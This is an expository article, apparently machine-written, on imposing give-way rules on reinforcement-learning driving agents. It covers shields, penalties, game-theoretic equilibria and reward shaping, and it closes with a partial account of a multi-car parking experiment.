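# Imposed Give-Way Rules and Cooperation Among Learning Agents

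## What an imposed give-way rule is

A give-way rule determines which of two agents must let the other go first when they cannot both go at once. Road traffic and shipping have such rules. Researchers also build them into machines that learn by trial and error in a shared space. The designer imposes the rule instead of leaving the machines to work out the order themselves.

In the simplest case, two cars approach a narrow passage between parked vehicles from opposite ends. If both drive in, they crash or block each other, and if both hold back, they lose time needlessly. Traffic flows when exactly one waits, and each car does better if the other waits.

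### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, the program driving each car is an agent. At every step the agent observes a state, such as the positions and speeds of the cars around it, and takes an action, such as braking or steering left. It then receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula computes from what happened. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave their simulated cars 0.25 for each waypoint they reached and deducted more for a collision the faster the car was moving. The agent's policy is what it has learned to do in each state, formally a function that assigns a probability to every available action.

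Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward that the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A reward of 1 for getting through the gap then counts as 1 now and as about 0.73 three steps later, so waiting costs the agent something even when waiting is sensible. Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, begins with a simple training method, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step the method moves the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

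Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the latest reward, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ is 0.9 in the example, and α sets how far one step moves the estimate. A table of these estimates soon becomes too large for realistic driving, so Tanner moves on to proximal policy optimisation, which trains a neural network to be the policy. Sisask and colleagues use the same method.

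Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define multi-agent reinforcement learning as the search for optimal policies for two or more artificial agents in a shared environment. Tanner uses a simple approach in which every car is an independent learner that improves its own reward and treats the other cars as part of its surroundings. This is difficult because the other cars are learning too, so the surroundings keep changing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that an agent's best action can then change over time even though it observes the same state. At the gap, for example, driving on is right only as long as the other car has a habit of waiting.

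The other car's delay doesn't affect an independent learner's reward. The learner yields when doing so increases its own reward, for instance by avoiding a crash. A designer who wants it to yield in other cases has to add something that makes it do so.

### Three ways to impose yielding

One way to impose a give-way rule is with a hard constraint, a filter that removes rule-breaking actions so that the car with the duty to wait cannot enter the gap. Researchers call such a filter a shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that computes the probability that each available action will lead to a broken safety rule within a fixed number of steps. It blocks an action if that probability is too high compared with the safest alternative. Because the comparison is relative, at least one action always remains. Their safety rule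 forbids states such as collisions, but a designer could use a give-way rule instead. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a shield at every training step, as a mask that marks each action as allowed or blocked.

A reward penalty still lets the agent drive into the gap out of turn, but reduces its reward when it does. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks in chess, shows how penalties and filters are related mathematically. A permitted action earns its normal reward, and a forbidden one earns minus a fixed penalty. A finite penalty only discourages the forbidden action. As the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy gives that action a probability of zero, which is what a filter achieves directly. This equivalence applies to the best policy, not to what an agent learns along the way, and an agent behind a filter may never find out that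 the forbidden action was bad.

The size of a finite penalty matters a great deal. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, by an amount drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each car. A car with a penalty below 0.25 lost less by running the light than it gained from a single waypoint. The low penalties were deliberate, since the researchers wanted a varied population of drivers. Penalties low enough for an agent to accept may also be useful in their own right. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a self-driving agent that plans its route (it does not learn) under traffic norms that carry penalty points, such as three for failing to stop when pedestrians are crossing. The points let the planner weigh one breach against another when the stakes are high and some non-compliance may be justified.

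Filters and penalties both need a test for whether an agent has broken the rule, and such a test is hard to write for yielding. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna treaty behind many national traffic codes, says that a driver who must give way may not proceed if doing so "might compel" other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. Whether a driver has complied therefore depends on what another driver would have had to do, which can't be determined from the position of a stop line or a record of who braked. Sisask and colleagues report that they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. Their red-light penalty was much easier to define, but some cars still avoided it by swinging into the oncoming lane, which the line did not cross.

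The third way leaves enforcement to the other agents, who punish rule-breakers with sanctions. A sanction is a punishment that one agent inflicts on another. For example, a car that lost a gap to a rule-breaker might block that rule-breaker at the next gap. The designer may supply the means of punishing or mark which acts count as offences, but each agent still needs a reason to give up time or reward to punish.

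Conventions can also emerge without being imposed. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained agents only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. They report that seven social driving behaviours emerged anyway, including obeying traffic signals and keeping to lanes. Orderly driving alone is therefore not evidence that an imposed rule caused it, so a study of such a rule needs a comparison group without one.

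The convention that agents learn can also be arbitrary. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, the agents sometimes learned to drive on the left and sometimes on the right, and the two conventions were incompatible. An imposed rule can at least give all agents the same convention.

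### Compliance and cooperation

Compliance means yielding when the rule requires it, whether or not anyone benefits. Cooperation means behaviour that leaves the group better off than if each agent pursued only its own reward. The two often coincide, so it is easy to measure one and report it as the other.

Drivers can all comply with a give-way rule without cooperating. Suppose four cars reach an unsigned crossroads at the same moment, one on each arm. Each must wait for any car on its right, and each has one there, so if all four follow the rule exactly, nobody moves. Human drivers solve this by waving someone through, which is not part of the rule. The treaty addresses a similar problem on steep mountain roads, where the driver going downhill must normally pull in for the one coming up. If one of them has to reverse, the downhill driver must do so unless reversing is clearly easier for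 the other. Without that exception, following the rule would sometimes inconvenience both drivers needlessly.

The tests by Sisask and colleagues come close to the opposite case. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The side-road car had a line in front of it, which the researchers treated as a yield line, although they had attached no penalty to it. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the main-road car gave way, the reverse of what a yield line requires. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the yielding changed in only one encounter, so the cars were evidently deciding which of them would yield on other grounds. It is debatable whether this counts as cooperation, since each car lost reward in a crash and so had its own reason to avoid one. A clearer example is a driver in a slow queue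 on a main road who lets a car out of a side street, losing two seconds to save the other driver a minute, when no rule requires it.

### Coverage, and the example of priority to the right

Coverage is the set of situations in which a rule applies and someone enforces it. In human traffic law, that set can have irregular boundaries even for a rule as short as priority to the right.

In countries that drive on the right, Article 18 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires drivers at intersections to give way to vehicles approaching from the right. The same article makes exceptions. A driver entering a road from a dirt track or private property must give way to everyone on that road, whichever side they come from, and road vehicles must give way to rail vehicles. Norway has adopted the rule, and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration tells drivers that it holds wherever traffic rules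 apply, including inside parking areas. However, a driver leaving a parking area must give way to all other traffic.

Signs and signals also override the rule. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Regulations relating to Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic (Traffic Rules)* rank a police officer's instructions above traffic lights, lights above give-way signs, and signs above the general rules. On a signposted priority road, a driver does not have to wait for a car coming out of a side road on the right. Two junctions with the same layout and cars can therefore require opposite behaviour because of one sign. A learning agent can get both right only if it observes the sign and has had a reason to attend to it.

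Coverage also depends on enforcement, which can be missing even where a rule plainly applies. The treaty requires states to align their traffic rules with its own, but Article 3 does not require them to penalize violations.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

There are at least four ways to ask whether agents that have learned to yield under a rule will still yield in other situations.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
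|---|---|---|
| The place | The rule and its enforcement | A junction that was not on the training map |
| The partner | The rule and its enforcement | A human driver, or a car with a different policy |
| Enforcement stops | The rule's wording and the situation | The designer removes the filter after training |
| The situation | Only the agent and what it has learned | A narrow passage, after training at junctions alone |

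New places and new partners test transfer within the rule, because the rule still requires yielding. Only the last row tests transfer beyond the rule. Experiments on learned yielding differ in which rows they test, and a good score at unfamiliar junctions is not evidence of how agents will behave in a passage where no rule applies.

Simply moving agents to a different environment can change the rule unintentionally. Sisask and colleagues trained their cars on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and then tested them in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They inspected 110 red-light violations from the tests and estimate that about 84% involved cars that had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counted as a violation but the training penalty did not.

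New partners raise a different problem, because one car has to yield and the other has to go. The Tartu cars had trained entirely in self-play, where every moving car around them ran the same policy, but in CARLA they met cars that did not run it. Sometimes a Tartu car pulled out to pass a vehicle ahead while one of CARLA's own cars was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

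The effect of ending enforcement depends on how the designer imposed the rule. Removing a penalty makes no immediate difference to an agent that has finished learning, but one that is still learning may discover that it no longer benefits from yielding. When a filter is removed, the agent immediately acts on whatever it learned while the filter was in place. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with agents playing a two-player version of the game Snake. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one. This was true even when the shield also gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it after training.

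How a car behaves in situations outside the rule depends on what it learned from following it. A car that waits for traffic from the right at junctions may have learned something as specific as "brake when a car appears on the right near crossing lanes", or something as broad as "let the other car through when waiting causes little delay". Both produce the same behaviour at the junctions in training, but only the broader lesson is useful in the narrow passage.

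Norwegian traffic law explicitly requires drivers to cooperate in ways that go beyond yielding at junctions. Where two lanes become one, the regulations suspend the usual duty to give way when changing lanes and require drivers to adjust their speeds so that vehicles go alternately. There is also a general duty of care. Section 3 of the Road Traffic Act, which the Norwegian Public Roads Administration quotes in its advice to cyclists, requires everyone to travel with consideration and caution so that they cause no damage or risk. Under the Administration's guidance on giving way, even drivers with priority have a responsibility to be alert and show consideration. On roads with a limit of 60 km/h or lower, for example, drivers must give way to a bus that signals to leave its stop, but the bus driver must still avoid danger. A penalty for failing to yield at junctions includes no such general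 duty. Unless the designer adds one, an agent will show consideration elsewhere only if its training happened to teach it more than the rule required.

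## What game theory and learning theory predict

An agent may follow a give-way rule because yielding is its best move even without a penalty, once the other agent is set on going, or only because the designer penalizes breaking the rule. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how to tell these cases apart. When enforcement ends, yielding should continue in the first case and fade in the second.

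### The narrow passage as a game of Chicken

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The game also describes the two cars at the narrow passage. Each car chooses to go or yield without seeing the other's choice. The rewards might be as follows, with this car's reward first in each cell.

| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
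|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| This car yields | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

In the usual version of Chicken, a player who yields prefers that the other yield too. Here, a car that yields does better if the other goes, because neither car moves if both wait.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has three. In two, one car always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both cars choose at random with the same probabilities. To find these probabilities, let p be the probability that the other car goes. Going then earns −10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 14p on average, and yielding earns p. The two are equal when p = 4/15, or about 27%. If both cars go with that probability, they crash in about 7% of encounters, both wait in about 54%, and one goes while the other yields in only 39%. Each car's expected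 reward is 4/15, or about 0.27.

Now suppose a rule gives priority to the car on the right, and each car is on the right half the time. If both follow the rule, each averages 2.5. Neither gains by breaking it, because a car that goes out of turn gets −10 instead of 1, and a car that waits despite having priority gets 0 instead of 4. Even a car that never had priority would earn 1 per encounter under the rule, which is better than 0.27.

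The game theorist Robert Aumann gave this kind of arrangement a general form. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a chance event that determines a suggested action for each player. Each player learns only its own suggestion. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. For two players, this means that for every suggested action a and every alternative b,

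Σ p(a, k) [u(a, k) − u(b, k)] ≥ 0

Here p(a, k) is the probability that this player's suggested action is a and the other's is k, u is this player's reward, and the sum runs over every k. At the passage, the chance event is which car is on the right. For a car that should yield, the sum is ½ × [1 − (−10)] = 5.5. For a car that should go, it is ½ × (4 − 0) = 2. Neither sum is negative, so the priority rule is a correlated equilibrium. Aumann points out that any mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, and the rule mixes the two in which one car goes and the other yields.

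In some games of Chicken, sharing priority equally leaves players worse off than choosing at random in equilibrium. In Aumann's example, players who both yield get 6 each, a player who goes alone gets 7 and leaves the other with 2, and both get 0 if both go. Taking turns gives each player an average of 4.5, while random choice in equilibrium gives 4⅔. Aumann's solution is for both players to yield in a third of encounters and for each to go alone in another third, which gives each an average of 5. A strict priority rule helps more at the narrow passage because crashes there bring large losses and neither player gains anything when both wait.

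The theory explains why a player would follow a suggestion that it expects others to follow, but not why it expects them to. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review laboratory experiments in which a mediator recommends actions to people. The great majority follow the recommendations, but it is hard to tell from the experiments why.

Biologists use much the same game to model animals competing for territory. John Maynard Smith described a strategy called "bourgeois", in which an animal fights if it is the owner and retreats if it is the intruder. Ownership only has to be a difference that both animals can recognise, like being on the right at the passage. It need not make the owner stronger or the territory more valuable to it. By Maynard Smith's test, such a strategy is stable if a few individuals using a different one could not do better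 against it. Among cars that all follow the priority rule, one that always went would average −3 and one that always yielded would average 0.5, while the rest would average 2.5. A rule giving priority to the left would be just as stable.

### When the car with priority brakes

So far we have assumed that the car with priority drives on whatever the other does. Suppose instead that it sees an intruder in time and always brakes. The intruder then gets 4, rather than the 1 it would get by yielding, and the car with priority gets 1. The sum in Aumann's condition becomes ½ × (1 − 4) = −1.5 for the car that should yield, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium.

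Braking is still the sensible response. Once the intruder is in the passage, the car with priority gets 1 if it brakes and −10 if it drives on. It could deter intruders by driving on, but it would get −10 in every crash.

A designer can restore the incentive to yield by penalizing breaches. If the designer deducts F for each detected breach and detects breaches with probability q, breaking the rule gives an average payoff of 4 − qF. Yielding is better only if qF is greater than 3. A penalty just above 3 is enough if the designer detects every breach, but it must exceed 30 if the designer detects one in ten. Sanctions by other agents could provide part of this penalty.

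If the car with priority brakes with probability b, an intruder's expected payoff is 4b − 10(1 − b) = 14b − 10, which is more than the 1 from yielding when b is above 11/14, or about 79%. Below that level, the risk of a crash deters intruders without any penalty. Above it, deterrence requires qF to be greater than 14b − 11, which rises to 3 when braking is certain, so a give-way rule depends more on enforcement as cars get better at avoiding crashes.

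That enforcement has to continue for as long as the agents keep learning, since nothing else makes yielding the better choice. A long record of compliance would not show that the penalty had become unnecessary, because an effective penalty produces the same record. If the car with priority drives on, however, the crash itself deters the car that should have yielded, and the designer can stop monitoring.

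Compliance also contributes less to cooperation when cars brake. A breach then swaps the two cars' rewards but leaves the total at 5. The group gains from enforcement only if breaches cause harm that the table leaves out, such as danger from hard braking or delays to cars behind.

Aumann's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows why a signal alone cannot solve this kind of problem. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In Aumann's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defects alone, each would average 3. But the loser of the toss could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too, so the arrangement would collapse.

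A hard constraint avoids the problem by removing the choice. Forges and Ray present a game, devised by Moulin and Vial, in which players acting in their own interest end up with 3 each. A random device could select combinations of actions that give them an average of 4 each, but players free to ignore its recommendations would do so. Suppose instead that each player must decide beforehand whether to bind itself to the device. If the other player is bound, a player earns 4 by binding itself too and at most 8/3 by acting freely. A car's owner might accept a filter for a similar reason, provided other cars had one too.

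### Social laws and the cost of obeying them

A designer also needs to know whether a rule prevents agents from doing their own jobs. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies how to choose rules for a group of robots before they start work. It defines a constraint as an action paired with a condition, and no agent may take the action in a state that meets the condition. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. "Do not enter the passage while a car is approaching from the right" is a social law with a single constraint, whose condition describes the rule's coverage. The paper assumes that every agent obeys, so a social law works like a hard constraint.

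A law that banned all movement would prevent every collision but leave the robots unable to work. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore require a law to be useful. The designer lists the states that agents may need to travel between, called focal states. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that will take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents legally do. A stricter law makes it easier for agents to predict one another but leaves each with fewer ways to reach its goal.

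Priority to the right can fail this test. If cars kept arriving from the right, a car could wait forever without anyone breaking the rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz also warn that simple rules of this kind quickly lead to deadlock. They developed alternatives for robots on an n-by-n grid. Under the simplest, all robots follow one winding loop through every square and never stop. They cannot collide and need no sensors, but a robot may have to travel around almost the whole grid to reach an adjacent square, which takes on the order of n² steps.

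Their more flexible law adds a network of one-way lanes. Where lanes cross, the robot that reached the edge of the crossing first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on a column has priority. Other provisions limit turns and control movement in the blocks between the lanes. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. In return for the extra time, the law guarantees that every robot arrives without a collision, and each robot can still choose its own destinations and the order in which to visit them.

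Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, which means that a computer can check a proposed law efficiently, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even if each state allows only a few moves. With that limit, it becomes tractable if three more conditions hold: the number of focal states is fixed, each journey has a plan that passes through a predictable sequence of states, and those plans are short. Dropping any one of these three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. It is also tractable for agents made up of a few separate parts, such as position and arm angle, if only a few laws affect each part. A designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the agents start, so a slow computation may be acceptable. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) later considered how to choose among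 several useful laws, using minimality and simplicity as criteria.

The theory's main limitation here is that it assumes every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that following some laws might be irrational if different designers build the agents. In the passage with braking, for example, a first-come, first-served rule would let every car through eventually, but a designer who cared only about one car would have it push in.

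### Why some penalties change nothing

When agents can break a rule, a penalty has to change which behaviour earns them the most. Some deductions cannot do this, however large they are. They come from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner, such as a bonus for moving closer to its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

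D(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount that the agent applies to later rewards.

Suppose a designer tries to discourage queue-jumping by giving the state "in the passage out of turn" a potential of −3 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, a car that enters out of turn loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it leaves on the next step, it receives 3, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 when discounted to the moment of entry, so it recovers the whole penalty. If it stays for an extra step, it receives 0.3 for that step and 3 on leaving. Their discounted values are 0.27 and 2.43, which also add up to 2.7.

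The same cancellation happens on any route. Each intermediate state adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same extra amount and their ranking does not change. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task, in which an agent that dies in lava receives the same discounted shaping total as one that reaches the goal, and only their task reward differs. A time limit that ends a run early can leave a remainder, but in that task, with a limit of 324 steps, it was at most about 4% of the largest potential.

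According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added reward keeps the set of best policies unchanged in every environment. A penalty that makes an agent yield against its own interest must therefore be a deduction that the agent does not get back.

A designer who uses such a deduction loses the guarantee against side effects. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer routes or delay the end of a task. For example, a car that earned a bonus for each second it waited might keep waiting after the passage was clear. Deducting once for each breach avoids that fault, but the agent may still find ways around the deduction, such as a detour that avoids junctions.

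Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based reward shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria, because each agent's best response to any fixed behaviour by the others remains the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved a similar result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. But when a game has several equilibria, shaping can influence which one the agents reach.

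Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two agents learning by Q-learning. The first agent could choose a safe outcome worth 9, or a gamble worth 10 if both agents then picked the same action and −10 if they did not. Each version ran 100 times. Without shaping, the agents settled on coordinating 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured a mismatch reduced it to zero, but the agents then chose the safe outcome, which is also an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when the researchers replaced the potentials with ordinary bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatch, which outweighed the loss of 10 and changed the equilibria.

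Devlin and Kudenko also proved that shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates in its Q-table, which explains these results. The agent later corrects these estimates from experience. At the passage, different starting estimates could lead the cars towards priority for the right instead of the left, since both are equilibria if neither car brakes, but they could not sustain a rule that cars gain by breaking.

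All these theorems concern which policy is best, not how quickly or reliably an agent finds it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses this limit and cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) on agents with deep neural networks. In those experiments, adding the same constant to every potential made shaping measurably more effective, although this should not change which policy is best.

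### How yielding could spread beyond the rule

This theory doesn't deal directly with situations outside a rule's coverage, but it supports some predictions about them. Suppose a penalty applies at junctions but not in narrow passages, and what a car does in a passage has no effect on its later encounters at junctions. A car that learns with a Q-table has separate entries for the two places. The penalty lowers the entry for going out of turn at a junction and leaves the passage entries unchanged. If the other cars also behave in passages as they did before, yielding should not transfer to passages at all. It can spread there only if at least one of these conditions fails.

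A penalty for not yielding at junctions can also change an agent's behaviour in passages, because a passage can look like a junction to the agent. A neural network does not store a separate entry for each situation, so training it in one situation changes its output in others. In a simplified example, a car estimates the advantage of yielding by adding up a weight for each feature it observes. At every junction in training, it observes a car on the right and crossing lane markings, and the penalty makes yielding 3 points more attractive. If the two features always appear together and their weights start equal, training raises each weight by 1.5. Yielding then also becomes 1.5 points more attractive in a passage with a car on the right but no crossing lane markings. The car changes its behaviour there only if going was previously better by less than 1.5 points.

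This kind of spread should depend on how a situation looks, whether or not yielding benefits anyone. A researcher could test for it by changing the lane markings while keeping the rewards the same. Training agents in passages without a penalty should reduce the spread. In the example, the weights would then settle at 3 for the lane markings and 0 for the car on the right, so yielding would not carry over.

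A penalty could also make an agent more willing to give up its own progress in general. In the same example, a third weight that applies in every situation would represent this willingness. Training would then raise all three weights by 1, so the car should yield more often everywhere, even where it has priority or where nothing resembles a junction, and take longer to reach its destination.

The two cars at the passage would both do better if both were slightly more cautious. If each goes with probability p, independently of the other, each car's expected payoff is 5p − 15p². Reducing p from the equilibrium value of 4/15 to 1/6 raises this payoff from 0.27 to its maximum of about 0.42. If p falls below 1/15, both cars do worse than in equilibrium because they are nearly always waiting for each other. Crashes still become rarer as p falls to 0, so a study that counted only crashes would miss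 this loss. Even the maximum is far below the 2.5 that cars earn when they can tell whose turn it is.

The remaining possibility is that other agents change in ways that make yielding more profitable. At the passage, if neither car brakes, yielding is the better choice whenever the other car goes more than 4/15 of the time. If cars used to priority at junctions also become bolder in passages, the cars they meet there have a reason to yield. But if the penalised cars become timid in passages, the cars they meet should learn to go instead of yielding.

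Devlin and Kudenko explain that a change in how one agent explores can give every agent different experiences to learn from. They cite work by Babes and Littman in which an agent with shaped rewards led an agent without them to a joint policy with a higher average reward. Agents that never faced a penalty should therefore change their behavior too. To rule out this effect, a researcher could train one agent under the rule while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Any extra yielding in situations the rule doesn't cover would then have to come from resemblance or general caution.

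A filter should spread yielding less than a penalty does. Because the agent cannot try going out of turn at a junction, it does not learn a preference for yielding that could carry over to a passage. Other agents may still adapt to its behaviour at junctions, so a filter could spread yielding indirectly.

### When enforcement stops and learning continues

An agent that is still learning when a penalty ends will discover the change only if it sometimes breaks the rule. Suppose that cars with priority always brake, and that the designer used to detect half of all breaches and deduct 8 for each one it detected. Breaking the rule then earned 4 − 4 = 0 on average, so the agent's estimate for breaking it is about 0, while its estimate for yielding is 1. Once enforcement stops, every breach earns 4. If the agent learns from each encounter separately, with a learning rate of 0.1, three breaches raise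 its estimate for breaking the rule to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, and it now prefers to break the rule. If it breaks the rule in 5% of encounters, three breaches take about 60 encounters on average.

If cars with priority drive on, cars without priority crash whenever they try going, and so learn that yielding is better. A temporary penalty can then establish a lasting convention. Cars without priority prefer to yield as long as those with priority go more than 4/15 of the time, and cars with priority prefer to go as long as those without it go less than 4/15 of the time. Once the penalty has moved the population past both thresholds, further learning strengthens the convention and the designer can withdraw the penalty.

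This convention is vulnerable if cars can see and react to one another. A car with priority that meets an occasional intruder does better by braking, so it has a reason to learn to brake. If cars with priority brake for intruders more than about 79% of the time, intruding becomes better than giving way, and the convention can break down. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect agents that react well to one another to keep complying after enforcement ends.

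Yielding that has spread outside the rule may disappear even sooner. If agents yield in a passage because it resembles a junction, their own rewards there never supported yielding, and they can learn this by trying to go, even while the penalty at junctions is still in force. After enforcement ends, the resemblance can also make agents that learn to push in at junctions more willing to do so in passages. General caution may fade more slowly because an agent that rarely goes gathers little evidence that going is rewarded. If yielding spread because other agents became bolder, it can persist without the penalty for as long as they go often enough to make yielding worthwhile.

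## The parking experiment, in which cars were penalised for not giving way

In a 2022 project at the University of Warwick, Tanner trained seven simulated cars to choose parking spaces, and penalised a car for holding on to a space when another car was closer to it. The penalty applied only in certain situations, but Tanner also recorded what the cars did in others. The study is therefore probably the most direct test of whether agents that learn to yield under a rule also yield where it doesn't apply. Tanner reports that they did, and calls the effect "leaking". However, under the study's definitions, the same result could occur even if no yielding spread beyond the rule. Tanner published the work as a preprint and a conference abstract, and there appears to be no published replication.

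### The car park and its rewards

The car park is a square with 36 spaces and no lanes or other road rules. In the standard set-up, stationary cars fill 16 of the spaces, which leaves 20 for the seven moving cars. Each car starts at a random position and has 200 steps to park. If it parks, crashes or runs out of time, it reappears somewhere else and tries again. Whenever a car parks, the simulation moves a distant stationary car into that space, so the number of free spaces stays the same.

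By default, each car tracks the nearest other car, whether moving or stationary, and the nearest free space. It observes the other car's position and speed and, if that car is moving, its declared goal. Tanner tried every combination of one to four tracked cars and one to four tracked spaces. The cars parked most reliably when they tracked one of each.

At every step a car chooses how to accelerate, how to steer, and whether to declare a space as its goal. Tanner calls a car that has declared no goal "exploring". Because steering is a separate choice, an exploring car can still drive straight towards a space.

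The default rewards for these choices are small compared with the reward for parking:

| What the car does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Parks in its declared space | 1 |
| Crashes | −1 |
| Uses another step | −0.001 |
| Moves closer to its declared space | 0.00075 |
| Declares a space after exploring | 0 |
| Continues exploring for a step | −0.002 |
| Drops or changes its declared goal | −0.05 |
| Keeps a "bad" goal for a step | 0 to −0.2, depending on the run |

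The last row is the give-way penalty. At its largest, five steps with a bad goal cancel out the reward for parking.

The cars are independent learners, but they all run the same policy. Tanner trained them with proximal policy optimisation for 16 million steps (the account of the give-way runs has "episodes" instead of "steps", apparently by mistake). The learning rate was zero for the last fifth of each run, so the policy stayed fixed while the software measured the cars' behaviour.

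### When a goal counts as bad

A car's goal is bad if another car is closer to the space and certain other conditions hold. Tanner calls each set of conditions a give-way context. The contexts differ in whether the closer car must be the one the first car is tracking, and whether it must have declared the same space as its goal.

| | The closer car has the same goal | The closer car has any goal, or none |
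|---|---|---|
| The closer car is tracked | (L, S) | (L, A) |
| The closer car may be anywhere | (G, S) | (G, A) |

Tanner's letters stand for local (L), global (G), same (S) and any (A). Suppose a car has declared a space 30 metres away, and the car it is tracking is 20 metres from that space. If both cars want the space, the situation belongs to all four contexts. If the tracked car is heading elsewhere, the situation belongs only to the two any-goal contexts, unless a third car is closer and wants the space.

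Every situation in (L, S) is also in (L, A) and (G, S), and (G, A) contains all three. Neither (L, A) nor (G, S) contains the other, since (L, A) includes tracked cars that are going elsewhere and (G, S) includes untracked cars that want the same space.

To find out whether yielding spread to untracked cars, Tanner needed contexts without the tracked ones, and named these (G⁺, S) and (G⁺, A). The printed definition of (G⁺, S) is the intersection of (G, S) and (L, S). That can't be right, because the intersection of a set with one of its own subsets is just the subset, here (L, S). The accompanying text describes situations in which the closer car is not tracked, so the definition should be a difference:

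(G⁺, S) = (G, S) \ (L, S) and (G⁺, A) = (G, A) \ (L, A)

A car cannot normally tell when an untracked car is closer to its space. In some runs, Tanner therefore also gave each car the distances from its space to the nearest car of any kind and to the nearest car that had declared that space as its goal. The study compares six schemes. Two use the normal observations and enforce a tracked context, either (L, S) or (L, A). The other four add the extra distances, and each enforces a different one of the four contexts.

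In each scheme, Tanner varied the penalty from 0 to −0.2 per step and measured conformity, the share of steps in a context on which the car changed its goal:

conformity to C = P(g′ ≠ g | C)

Here g is the car's current goal, g′ is the goal it chooses next, and C is the context. The software divides the number of times a car gave way when it should have by the total number of times it should have. The study presents the results as plots and gives few exact figures.

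### What the cars did

With no penalty for failing to give way, the cars did not give way in any context. Tanner considers this unsurprising because each car pursues only its own reward. But the other rewards also discouraged giving way. Dropping a goal was penalised as much as 50 steps of driving time, so a car had reason to keep an unpromising goal even if it might have found another space sooner elsewhere. Removing this penalty would have caused a different problem, since in separate runs, cars penalised less than 0.005 for changing their goals mostly came to a halt and rarely parked.

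Once there was a penalty, the cars conformed in every context that the scheme covered. The broadest scheme applied the same penalty in every context, which allowed Tanner to compare them directly. Conformity was highest towards tracked cars with the same goal, followed by untracked cars with the same goal, tracked cars with any goal, and finally untracked cars with any goal. The cars were more willing to give up a space that the closer car wanted, whether or not they were tracking that car. This makes sense even for a selfish car, as it was likely to lose such a space anyway.

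Tanner saw two further results as signs that a broad rule affected behaviour generally. In the first, the any-goal rule for tracked cars produced more yielding in same-goal conflicts than a rule that covered only those conflicts. Tanner suggests that the any-goal rule applies more often, so the cars incur more penalties and have more experience to learn from.

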